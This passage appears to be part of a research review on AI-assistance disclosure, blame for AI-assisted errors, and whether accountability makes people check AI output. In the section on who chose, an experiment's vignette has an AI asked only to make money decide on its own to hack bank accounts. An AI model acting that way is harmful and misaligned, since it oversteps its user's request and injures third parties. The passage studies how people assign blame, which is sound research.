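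Losing one minute in ten may not matter much, but if 50 of the 100 submissions had labels, the unlabelled ones would get only 7.7 minutes each. Moving time to labelled work makes sense if it contains more faults. If it doesn't, reviewers will probably find fewer faults overall, because the early minutes spent on a submission usually reveal more than the later ones.

Readers may also trust unlabelled work more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research on credibility warnings in which people believed unmarked items more when other items carried a warning. This *implied truth effect* persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy. People may understandably assume that an item without a fact-checking warning passed the check. An AI label concerns only how an item was made, so its absence is no evidence of accuracy. Even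 so, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI-generated pictures made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures.

The effect of a label may also depend on how common people think AI is in the surrounding material. In an experiment that the same 2026 paper summarises, readers saw human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts and were told that an AI had written some of them. This lowered their trust only when they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. If a software team labels nearly every patch, reviewers may therefore stop reacting to the label. They would then stop neglecting unlabelled work, but would also stop taking any extra care with labelled work.

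Nobody has yet shown this kind of neglect in code review. Khojah and colleagues compared each passage with the same passage under the other condition, but did not report whether labelling one passage took time away from the rest of the file. Tang and colleagues found a possible sign of neglect. Participants who knew that the code came from Copilot spent 49 seconds per task reading the instructions, compared with 67 for the others. The instructions included some of the correct values needed to spot the errors. The informed group still repaired more bugs, so any harm from reading less was smaller than the benefit of knowing.

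### What reviewers ask for

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about reviewing pull requests (proposed code changes) that seemed to be mostly written by AI. Most (77.8%) reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. One complained that a tool saves the author ten minutes but takes an hour of the reviewer's time. The survey relied on reviewers' own accounts of what they do and did not test a disclosure rule or a label.

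The researchers use the term *reviewability debt* for the work that falls to a reviewer when a change looks complete but its author has not explained its purpose, limited its scope, tested it properly or arranged for somebody to maintain it. An AI label might help the reviewer anticipate this work, but the reviewer still has to do it.

Respondents were more suspicious of AI-authored changes. They said whether they would accept changes that had passed the project's automated tests if no further explanation was given. For documentation, 85.4% were likely to accept a human's change and 66.9% an AI's. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 52.3% for a human's change and 19.7% for an AI's. Automated tests can easily miss a small change in behaviour, so reviewers have to rely on the author's understanding. These gaps probably overstate the effect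 of AI authorship, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, because the question about AI always came second and emphasised human explanation more.

Before reviewing an AI-authored change in detail, 66.5% of respondents wanted it to pass its tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing a review was a vague description that seemed AI-generated (64.9%). About half also put off very large changes that the author had not split up, and changes in behaviour without tests. Only 13.4% said they reviewed AI-authored work last, but this practice still gives contributors another reason not to disclose their AI use.

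Passing tests is weaker evidence that code works when the AI also wrote the tests, as with Torvalds's patches. One respondent stopped skimming generated tests after seeing too many that looked thorough but missed important cases. Others asked for evidence that is harder to produce by accident. For a bug fix, the author could supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. For a claimed speedup, the author could supply measurements, and for a database change, the results of a trial run and a plan for undoing it. A third of the 171 usable suggestions for new team rules were for evidence matched to the type of change.

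The prompt can also help, because it gives reviewers something to compare the code with. Fourteen of the 32 participants in the eye-tracking study used it. Some treated it as a specification and looked back and forth between it and the code, while others read it first to understand what the code was for. One labelled passage supposedly came from a request for a Celsius-to-kelvin conversion, but the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. A reviewer could notice the mismatch by comparing the two, although the function's name also revealed it.

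Khojah and colleagues recommend making prompts available on demand instead of pasting them into the code, where they would distract reviewers who don't want them. They add that a reviewer may need the whole conversation if the author and the AI exchanged many messages. Reading all of a long session with a coding agent could take longer than reading the patch, so a short statement of what the author asked for and what they later changed may be more practical.

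Rahman and colleagues conclude that "disclosure alone is too weak". They propose recording what the AI generated, what a person revised, what tests were run, which assumptions remain unchecked and who will maintain the result. This resembles an assistance record but adds the unchecked assumptions and responsibility for maintenance. The proposal fits what reviewers say they need, but neither research team tested whether prompts, test results or fuller records help reviewers find more faults. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of software repositories in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. This is not good evidence that the policies improved checking, because projects with careful reviewers may have been more likely to adopt them.

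A project can ask every contributor for a clear purpose, relevant tests and a named maintainer, whether or not they used AI. Reviewers can see when these are missing, but they cannot tell when an author has chosen to leave off an AI label.

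## Who is held responsible when AI-assisted work goes wrong

Suppose a software patch labeled as AI-assisted crashes thousands of servers. Its author might escape some of the blame because people can also blame the AI, in which case an attribution rule could give careless people an excuse. Or colleagues might regard the AI as a mere tool and blame the author, who chose to use it and could have checked the result. Honest people may then take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

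Researchers have tested these predictions by telling people that an AI took part in something that went wrong and asking who was responsible. None of the experiments tested a rule requiring people to credit AI assistance. Participants usually learned about the AI from the researchers' description of the case, not from a label added by the AI's user.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

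Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. Ordinary machines pose no problem because the manufacturer specifies how they behave and the operator can plan accordingly. For example, people who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

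A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings in use. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*, where nobody had enough control over the machine's action to be fairly held responsible for it.

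Matthias considered the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it. He rejected it for his example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the makers intended that system for places without experts. Attribution rules usually apply where an expert is available, and the Linux kernel project, for example, requires a human signature. But signing for work doesn't give a person control over it, so someone who signs for code they can't understand is formally responsible but still fails Matthias's test.

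*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

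Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she criticizes the coverage for singling them out and largely ignoring the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. Because she chose famous accidents, her cases show that moral crumple zones occur but not how common they are.

Matthias and Elish can both be right, because he asks whom we may justly blame, while she describes whom people blame in practice. When there is a responsibility gap, people can still blame somebody who doesn't deserve it.

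### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, in which people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Participants read about a person who processed loan applications at a bank with a teammate, which was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for others. An audit later found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the description didn't reveal which teammate had caused it. Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, with 100 meaning that the human was wholly responsible.

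The human received between 7 and 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. (The paper reports 14 as the largest difference, but the averages in its text imply 13.) The difference appeared whether participants judged somebody else or imagined themselves in the team, and whether the mistake was serious or only required another team to correct some file numbers.

In Nyilasy and colleagues' first experiment, participants with an AI teammate took 48 points of responsibility, slightly less than half, while those with a human teammate took 41. In the other two tests of self-blame, participants took slightly less than half with a human teammate and somewhat more than half with an AI. The researchers were struck that people accepted blame they could have put on a machine, but these results are a little less dramatic than that suggests.

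People also disagreed more about how to divide responsibility when one teammate was an AI. In the second experiment's serious case, the standard deviation of their answers was 11 points for two humans and 23 for a human and an AI. Most participants evidently split responsibility roughly evenly between two humans, but had no such default for a human and an AI. An employee who works with AI can therefore expect more blame on average, but can't easily predict how much a particular boss will assign.

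The researchers attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*, or how free each teammate seems to act independently. Participants in the second experiment rated the human's relative autonomy about 18 points higher when the teammate was an AI. This gap statistically accounted for 5.3 points (44%) of a 12.2-point difference in responsibility. Participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

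The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence that the effect exists. None of the experiments varied how much autonomy the AI had. Participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, using similar sliders, and may have tried to be consistent. The researchers did not preregister any of the studies, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis before seeing the data. However, the effect appeared in all four experiments and was substantial in three, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

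The sliders are a bigger problem for anyone writing a rule, because they forced participants to choose between the human and the AI. Those who thought the bank or the AI's developer was mainly at fault had no way to say so. Others may have moved the slider toward the human only because they thought a computer program can't be responsible for anything. The experiments also had no group in which the human worked alone, so they don't show that using AI makes people more blameworthy than working without it.

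### When people know who chose

The results differ when people know who made the harmful choice. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants about an AI system that stole money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

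In the first experiment, the user asked the AI to make money, and the AI decided to do it by hacking. On average, the 50 participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. Two later experiments, whose blame ratings are below, varied who gave the instruction and who decided to hack.

| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
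| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the user to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the user to make money, and the user chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

When only one of them had chosen to hack, participants blamed that one more, whether human or AI. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they blamed the human more in either role. An AI that obeyed a criminal order received 47 points, while a person who obeyed the same order from an AI received 87. Participants seem to have assumed that a person can refuse. For people who follow AI recommendations at work, this is a discouraging result, since "the AI told me to" was a poor excuse. (Hacking a bank is obviously wrong, though, and people may be more forgiving of someone who follows bad advice that looked reasonable.)

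The 74 points of blame for the AI in the second row don't necessarily conflict with Nyilasy's finding that people blame the human teammate, because the experiments described different situations. Participants in the loan experiments were never told who had made the mistake, so they had to guess who had been in charge. Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the AI had picked the illegal method itself. Their user was a customer who had made an innocent request, while the human in the loan experiments was a bank employee whose job included checking the result.

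How much participants blamed the user also depended on who or what else was involved. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored the results, participants gave the developer a large share of responsibility for causing the harm. Ratings of the user were lower than in an earlier experiment, especially when the user had made only the innocent request, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user who had made the innocent request then received 28 points of blame, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system.

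An AI label that names a product and its maker might therefore protect the user more than a generic "LLM" tag would. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers compared groups they had recruited for different experiments rather than assigning people to groups at random, and nobody in the stories added a label.

### Punishing people who follow advice

Participants may be harsher or kinder when rating on a slider than they would be with money at stake. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with real payments. Some people first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity. Before choosing, they read advice from GPT-4, advice from another person, or no advice. The advice recommended either the selfish or the generous option.

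Then 633 Americans decided how severely to punish each kind of choice. They had 70 points, worth real money, and could spend up to 20 of them. Each point took three from the person they were punishing. On average, they spent these amounts on punishing people who had chosen selfishly.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From AI | From a human |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

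Evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. Compared with that, following bad AI advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring good AI advice increased it by about a tenth. Human advice had almost the same effects. The evaluators could hardly have overlooked whether the advice came from an AI or a person, because they answered questions about its source before each decision and each judged every combination.

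This is the clearest support for the prediction that people can shift blame onto an AI, but the benefit is limited. AI advice reduced people's punishment no more than human advice did, and people who followed it still received four-fifths of the usual punishment. The evaluators held people who followed AI advice slightly more responsible than people who followed human advice, by 2 to 3 points out of 100, but they weren't willing to pay to act on that difference. Leib and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating.

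### How responsible overseers feel

How responsible overseers feel can differ from how responsible other people judge them to be. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on overseers' own sense of responsibility, in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one. A simulated AI had greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one. In the final round, every available action led to a crash, so everyone had experienced a failure before they said how responsible they felt.

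People with a single option felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. People with one option could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

Giving the drone's overseer a single option was the only restriction that made decisions more accurate, but it also weakened the overseer's sense of responsibility. Cutting the list from six options to two did not detectably improve safety. Faas and colleagues worry that designers might try to keep both the accuracy and the sense of responsibility by adding a second option that nobody could sensibly pick. The overseer might then feel responsible without having gained any control.

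The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. The experiment also measured feelings of responsibility, which may not make people check more carefully. Still, it gives organisations a reason to look at what their overseers can actually do. Someone who can realistically only click "approve" may not feel responsible for the result, but outsiders could easily assume they were in charge, which would put them in Elish's moral crumple zone.

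### Real choices

Most of these results fit the explanation that people assign responsibility to whoever appears to have had a real choice. The drone supervisors felt less responsible when they had nothing to choose between. The hacking AI received most of the blame when it had picked the method itself. When nobody knew who had caused a bad loan, participants put more of the responsibility on the employee, whom they considered freer than the AI.

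This explanation doesn't account for every result. An AI that chose both its goal and its method received no more blame than one that chose only its method. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people were free to ignore the advice, yet evaluators still judged them somewhat more leniently when they had received selfish advice. Evaluators apparently saw choice as a matter of degree and thought persuasion made it slightly less free.

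If the explanation is broadly right, a bare AI label leaves readers to guess who made the decisions, and in a workplace they will tend to assume the person did. An assistance record could support or weaken that assumption. It might show that a programmer rejected a test that would have caught the fault, or that her manager gave her four minutes to review 2,000 lines of generated code. An organisation that wants to judge responsibility fairly should therefore ask what the person could check and change, as well as what the AI did. No experiment has compared how people assign blame after seeing a bare label and after seeing such a record.

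### Less credit, the same blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that AI users can lose credit for good work and still be just as much to blame for bad work. They reason that a person has to contribute effort or talent, or make some sacrifice, to deserve credit, but only has to be careless to deserve blame. Someone who spends two minutes generating a medical leaflet and publishes it without reading it deserves little praise if it helps patients, but does deserve blame if it harms them.

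Some of the researchers who made this philosophical argument about what people deserve later tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore in mid-2023. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and put it online. In different versions of the story, Robin used a standard language model, a model trained further on Robin's own writing, or no AI, and the post was either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

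The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used a standard model instead of no AI. A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore.

| Country | Credit for the helpful post | Blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Credit fell in all three countries, while blame rose in Britain and did not fall significantly in the other two. The study had only about 75 people per group in Britain and the United States, so it could have missed a small change in the American blame ratings. The researchers' preregistered predictions did not include the comparison with no AI, although it follows directly from their earlier argument.

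In Britain and the United States, Robin recovered most of the lost credit by using the personalised model. In China the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. In all three countries, credit for writing with the personalised model was not significantly lower than credit for writing without AI. Participants may have felt that a model trained on Robin's earlier work still drew on Robin's effort. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that workers who kept creative control recovered most of their lost pay.

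In every version of the story, Robin only skimmed the post before publishing it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that using AI doesn't excuse carelessness, but not the broader claim that AI users keep all the blame however careful they are. Someone who checked the facts carefully but missed an error might receive more sympathy.

The asymmetry matters to attribution rules because authors who disclose AI use give up some credit if the work succeeds and gain no clear protection if it fails. Earp and colleagues point out that this could discourage disclosure. Porsdam Mann and colleagues nevertheless want publishers to make disclosure mandatory, because people who vet a text need to know that it requires extra attention, and because undisclosed AI use would earn people credit they don't deserve. Since these benefits go to other people, authors are unlikely to disclose AI use out of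 self-interest.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have sanctioned lawyers whose filings cited cases that an AI had invented. Leib and colleagues mention one lawyer who filed documents containing false information in October 2024. An investigation found that he had relied on AI tools, and a judge recommended a fine of $15,000. Lawyers in similar cases have received fines of $1,000 to $15,000.

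In these cases, as in the experiments, blaming the AI did not excuse the person who used it. A lawyer can look up a citation before filing it, so the lawyers had a real choice even if the AI produced the error.

The fines don't show whether disclosure would have changed the outcome. In the October 2024 case, an investigation revealed the AI use after the lawyer had filed the false material. A label on the filing might have prompted the court or the other side to check the citations sooner, but it would not have corrected them. Measuring the effect of disclosure on the fine would require comparing lawyers who made similar errors, some of whom had disclosed their AI use before anybody found a problem. The range of fines alone is not enough, because the cases may also have differed in how much harm the errors caused and how the lawyers behaved afterwards.

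### Radiologists and mock jurors

Experiments with mock jurors, who judge hypothetical cases, come closer to testing how disclosure affects court cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, warned that the radiologist could be worse off than if they had missed the same abnormality without any AI.

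According to Penn State, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist and the AI had agreed on the interpretation than when they had disagreed. Research on treatment decisions has had similar results. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation before a patient came to harm. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the American evidence shows that lay jurors are more likely to hold liable doctors who reject AI advice, though this may not apply in countries where court-appointed experts decide such questions.

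Doctors who know about these attitudes have a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it. If they follow a wrong recommendation, they can partly defend themselves by pointing to the AI's advice, but if they wrongly overrule a correct one, they look worse than if there had been no AI. This could lead to more commission errors, in which doctors follow wrong recommendations.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who were told the AI's error rates judged the radiologist less severely for missing something the AI had found.

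An invented example shows why jurors need to know an AI's error rates. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a brain bleed, and an AI flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 scans without a bleed. Only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, but the case that reaches a jury is one where the flag was correct. Ignoring the AI looks reckless to jurors who haven't heard about the 99 false alarms.

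How the radiologist reviewed the scan can also affect whether jurors assign blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors, split at random into two groups, considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if the bleed was missed in two reviews. The researchers didn't test why, but jurors may have taken the second review as a sign that the radiologist had not simply deferred to the AI.

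These experiments show that information about AI use can change a verdict, although real juries hear far more evidence than mock jurors do. The effect depended on what the AI found, how often it is wrong, and how the radiologist reviewed the scan, which a label saying only that AI was used would leave out. A hospital that wanted jurors to know these things would have to record them before anything went wrong. Those records would also be evidence of every time a radiologist overruled an AI that turned out to be right.

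## Whether accountability makes users check AI output

People who expect to answer for mistakes might check AI output well enough to prevent them. An attribution rule can have this effect only if it makes people expect to be held accountable. Researchers have tested accountability, reminders of responsibility and payments for correct answers, but not as part of a rule that requires people to credit AI.

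### Errors people make with a good aid

Much of this research began with cockpit automation, long before language models. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions at another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

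Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions (commission errors), although checking the gauges or map would have revealed the mistakes. Only one student made no commission errors.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer right on the other 12. An organisation that looked only at the total would see an improvement and might never notice the new errors.

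The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so blind trust doesn't explain their errors. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). This is a reason to try making people feel responsible again, but not proof that it would work. The students answered the question afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did.

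In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried simpler remedies. Some students were told they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map, and others that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. This group averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.31 for those who were only required to check and 3.84 for those told that checking was optional. Neither requiring checks by itself nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each direction made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

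Some of the students worked in pairs, with both partners responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made as many errors as students working alone, so requiring a second person to sign off on work may not lead to more checking.

### Assigned and felt accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability in a flight simulation. Before the task, the researchers made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students checked the automation more and were less prone to automation errors than students who were not accountable. *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on hiring software, summarises these results.

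In a smaller accountability experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites both experiments as evidence that accountability reduces errors, but points out that a researcher was present as an authority figure. No authority figure is present when someone uses a chatbot at home.

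Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The differences could come from feeling unobserved rather than from expecting an interview. The game didn't measure whether people caught their automated partner's mistakes.

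Making professionals accountable had less effect. In another simulator experiment, airline pilots who flew with modern computerised cockpits met events that the automation missed or got wrong. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported a similar link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*.

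The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking instruments only when they went back through the pilots' data, and they had not controlled which pilots felt accountable. The link therefore does not show that employers should make people feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. The experiment may also have added little to the accountability pilots already felt from their training and the usual consequences of a mistake. If so, an attribution rule would make more difference to casual contributors than to professionals who already expect to be questioned.

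### Reminders in a hiring task

*Check the box!* tested written instructions, which are closer to what a rule can do. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, imagined that they were recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that appeared to contain an AI's assessments. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' own pages.

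All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that an AI had calculated the scores, that similar systems could make errors, and that it was therefore essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

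| | Basic description only | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 (significant) | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot interviews, second job | 15 | 32 (significant) | 18 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 (significant) | 4.16 |

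The warning about errors increased checking on some measures, but not on most. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on how much people checked, although participants who read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the basic group).

Neither instruction improved participants' choices. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room for improvement. Some of the extra checking was also misdirected. For the second job, the warning significantly increased only the attention participants paid to the applicants' interviews with a chatbot, which they didn't need to open to see the planted errors. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly. Working harder on a check may make people more confident in the result whether or not they find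 anything.

The warning also included an instruction to check, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Skitka's results suggest it was the warning, since students who were only told to check made about as many errors as students who weren't told to.

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly reports a further analysis of the same experiment, since the participants, tasks and instructions match, so it should not count as a replication. Malin and colleagues traced participants' clicks through 186 selections. In 31 of them, the participant never opened any applicant's details, and all 31 contained errors. In the rest, people who spread their attention evenly across the applicants chose better than those who concentrated on a few, and neither reminder changed that relationship. The applicant at the top of the AI's ranking usually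 got the most attention. Malin and colleagues therefore recommend changing the dashboard, for example by showing applicants in random order, rather than telling recruiters about their legal duties.

### A bonus and immediate feedback

Stronger incentives change how people use a modern chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and they could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time, according to *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026).

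The third experiment had 450 participants. About half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong AI advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed correct AI advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
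| Correct answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers without access to AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

(The figures on rejecting and following advice cover only puzzles for which participants opened the chat.)

Participants rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the correct advice, so they did not simply become more suspicious. If rejecting advice counts as flagging an error, *d′*, which measures how well people tell faulty work from sound work, rises from roughly 0.3 to 1.2.

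Even so, people followed most of the wrong advice. The bottom two rows of the table show that the bonus and feedback raised accuracy by 22 percentage points when people worked without AI, but by only 15 points when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice therefore left participants with the bonus and feedback 19 points below their accuracy without AI, compared with 12 points for the others. This comparison is rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI, but it suggests that the incentives made people think harder in general without making wrong advice less harmful.

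Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. Feedback might account for much of the combined effect, since participants who follow the AI and immediately learn that its answer was wrong have good reason to distrust the next one. Programmers and recruiters seldom learn of errors so quickly. Participants also did not have to explain their answers, so the experiment tested only the part of accountability that involves rewards for being right. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map", and that the next step is field studies in medicine, law and education.

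### Answering for the result or for the method

People under *outcome accountability* answer for whether they got the right result, while people under *process accountability* answer for how they reached it. An editor uses outcome accountability when disciplining a reporter for every published error, and process accountability when asking how the reporter confirmed each quotation, whether or not any was wrong.

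*Check the box!* suggests that its reminder failed partly because it told participants they were responsible for the selection decision, which is an outcome. The paper cites research from the 1990s in which people performed better when they were responsible for the process, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. This explanation is only partial, because the same participants also expected questions about their reasoning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, by contrast, reduced errors by making students accountable for accuracy, which is also an outcome.

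Larger and longer-running evidence also supports holding people accountable for outcomes. In a ten-month tournament, more than a thousand forecasters were randomly assigned to answer for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable only for method, and their lead grew over time. Forecasters who answered for both were also more accurate than the method-only group. But accountability for method led forecasters to share knowledge that made other people more accurate.

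These results may differ because of how soon people find out whether they were right. Forecasters and Wharton participants could learn from their outcomes and adjust. A programmer may not hear about a fault in a patch until months later, and a recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. When outcomes arrive late or not at all, outcome accountability gives people a reason to worry but little information about what to do differently. Process accountability gives them something useful to do now if the required checks find errors. If nobody knows which checks work, people can easily end up documenting checks that don't find errors.

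Under a sensible rule for most AI-assisted work, authors would describe their checks at the time and later learn of any errors they missed. The tournament's results for people held accountable for both their process and their results give this some support, but nobody has tested it on people checking AI output.

### Reminders, signatures and evidence of checks

Reminding people that they are responsible, asking them to sign, and asking them to show what they checked may affect them quite differently, although rule-makers often treat the three as interchangeable.

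In the hiring experiment, reminding people of their duty changed the motives they reported but had no clear effect on what they did. People can also easily ignore a reminder when nobody follows it up, and a reminder can't give them control they don't have. The drone supervisors who had only one available option felt less responsible, and telling them that they were in charge would not have given them another option.

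A signed declaration identifies who will have to answer if something goes wrong, but none of these experiments tested whether it makes people check. It might do so if they know from the start that they will have to sign and expect somebody to ask questions. According to Wilkins's summary of a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide. Someone who first sees the declaration on a submission form has already done the work, and ticking the box is quicker than going back to check it.

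Asking people to show how they checked the AI's output tells them what to do as well as who is responsible for it. It also gives a reviewer something to question, but it creates accountability only if someone might read what they submit.

An ongoing trial may help separate these effects. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, are asking people to forecast product demand with help from an AI tool. Some participants are accountable for the tool's errors, while others are told that a separate analytics team is accountable. A further experiment will vary, one at a time, who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. A signature mainly settles who is to blame, while a statement of what was checked makes monitoring easier. Each experiment should have about 400 participants, and the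 trial is due to end in December 2027.

Their main measure is the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (AI forecast − initial forecast).

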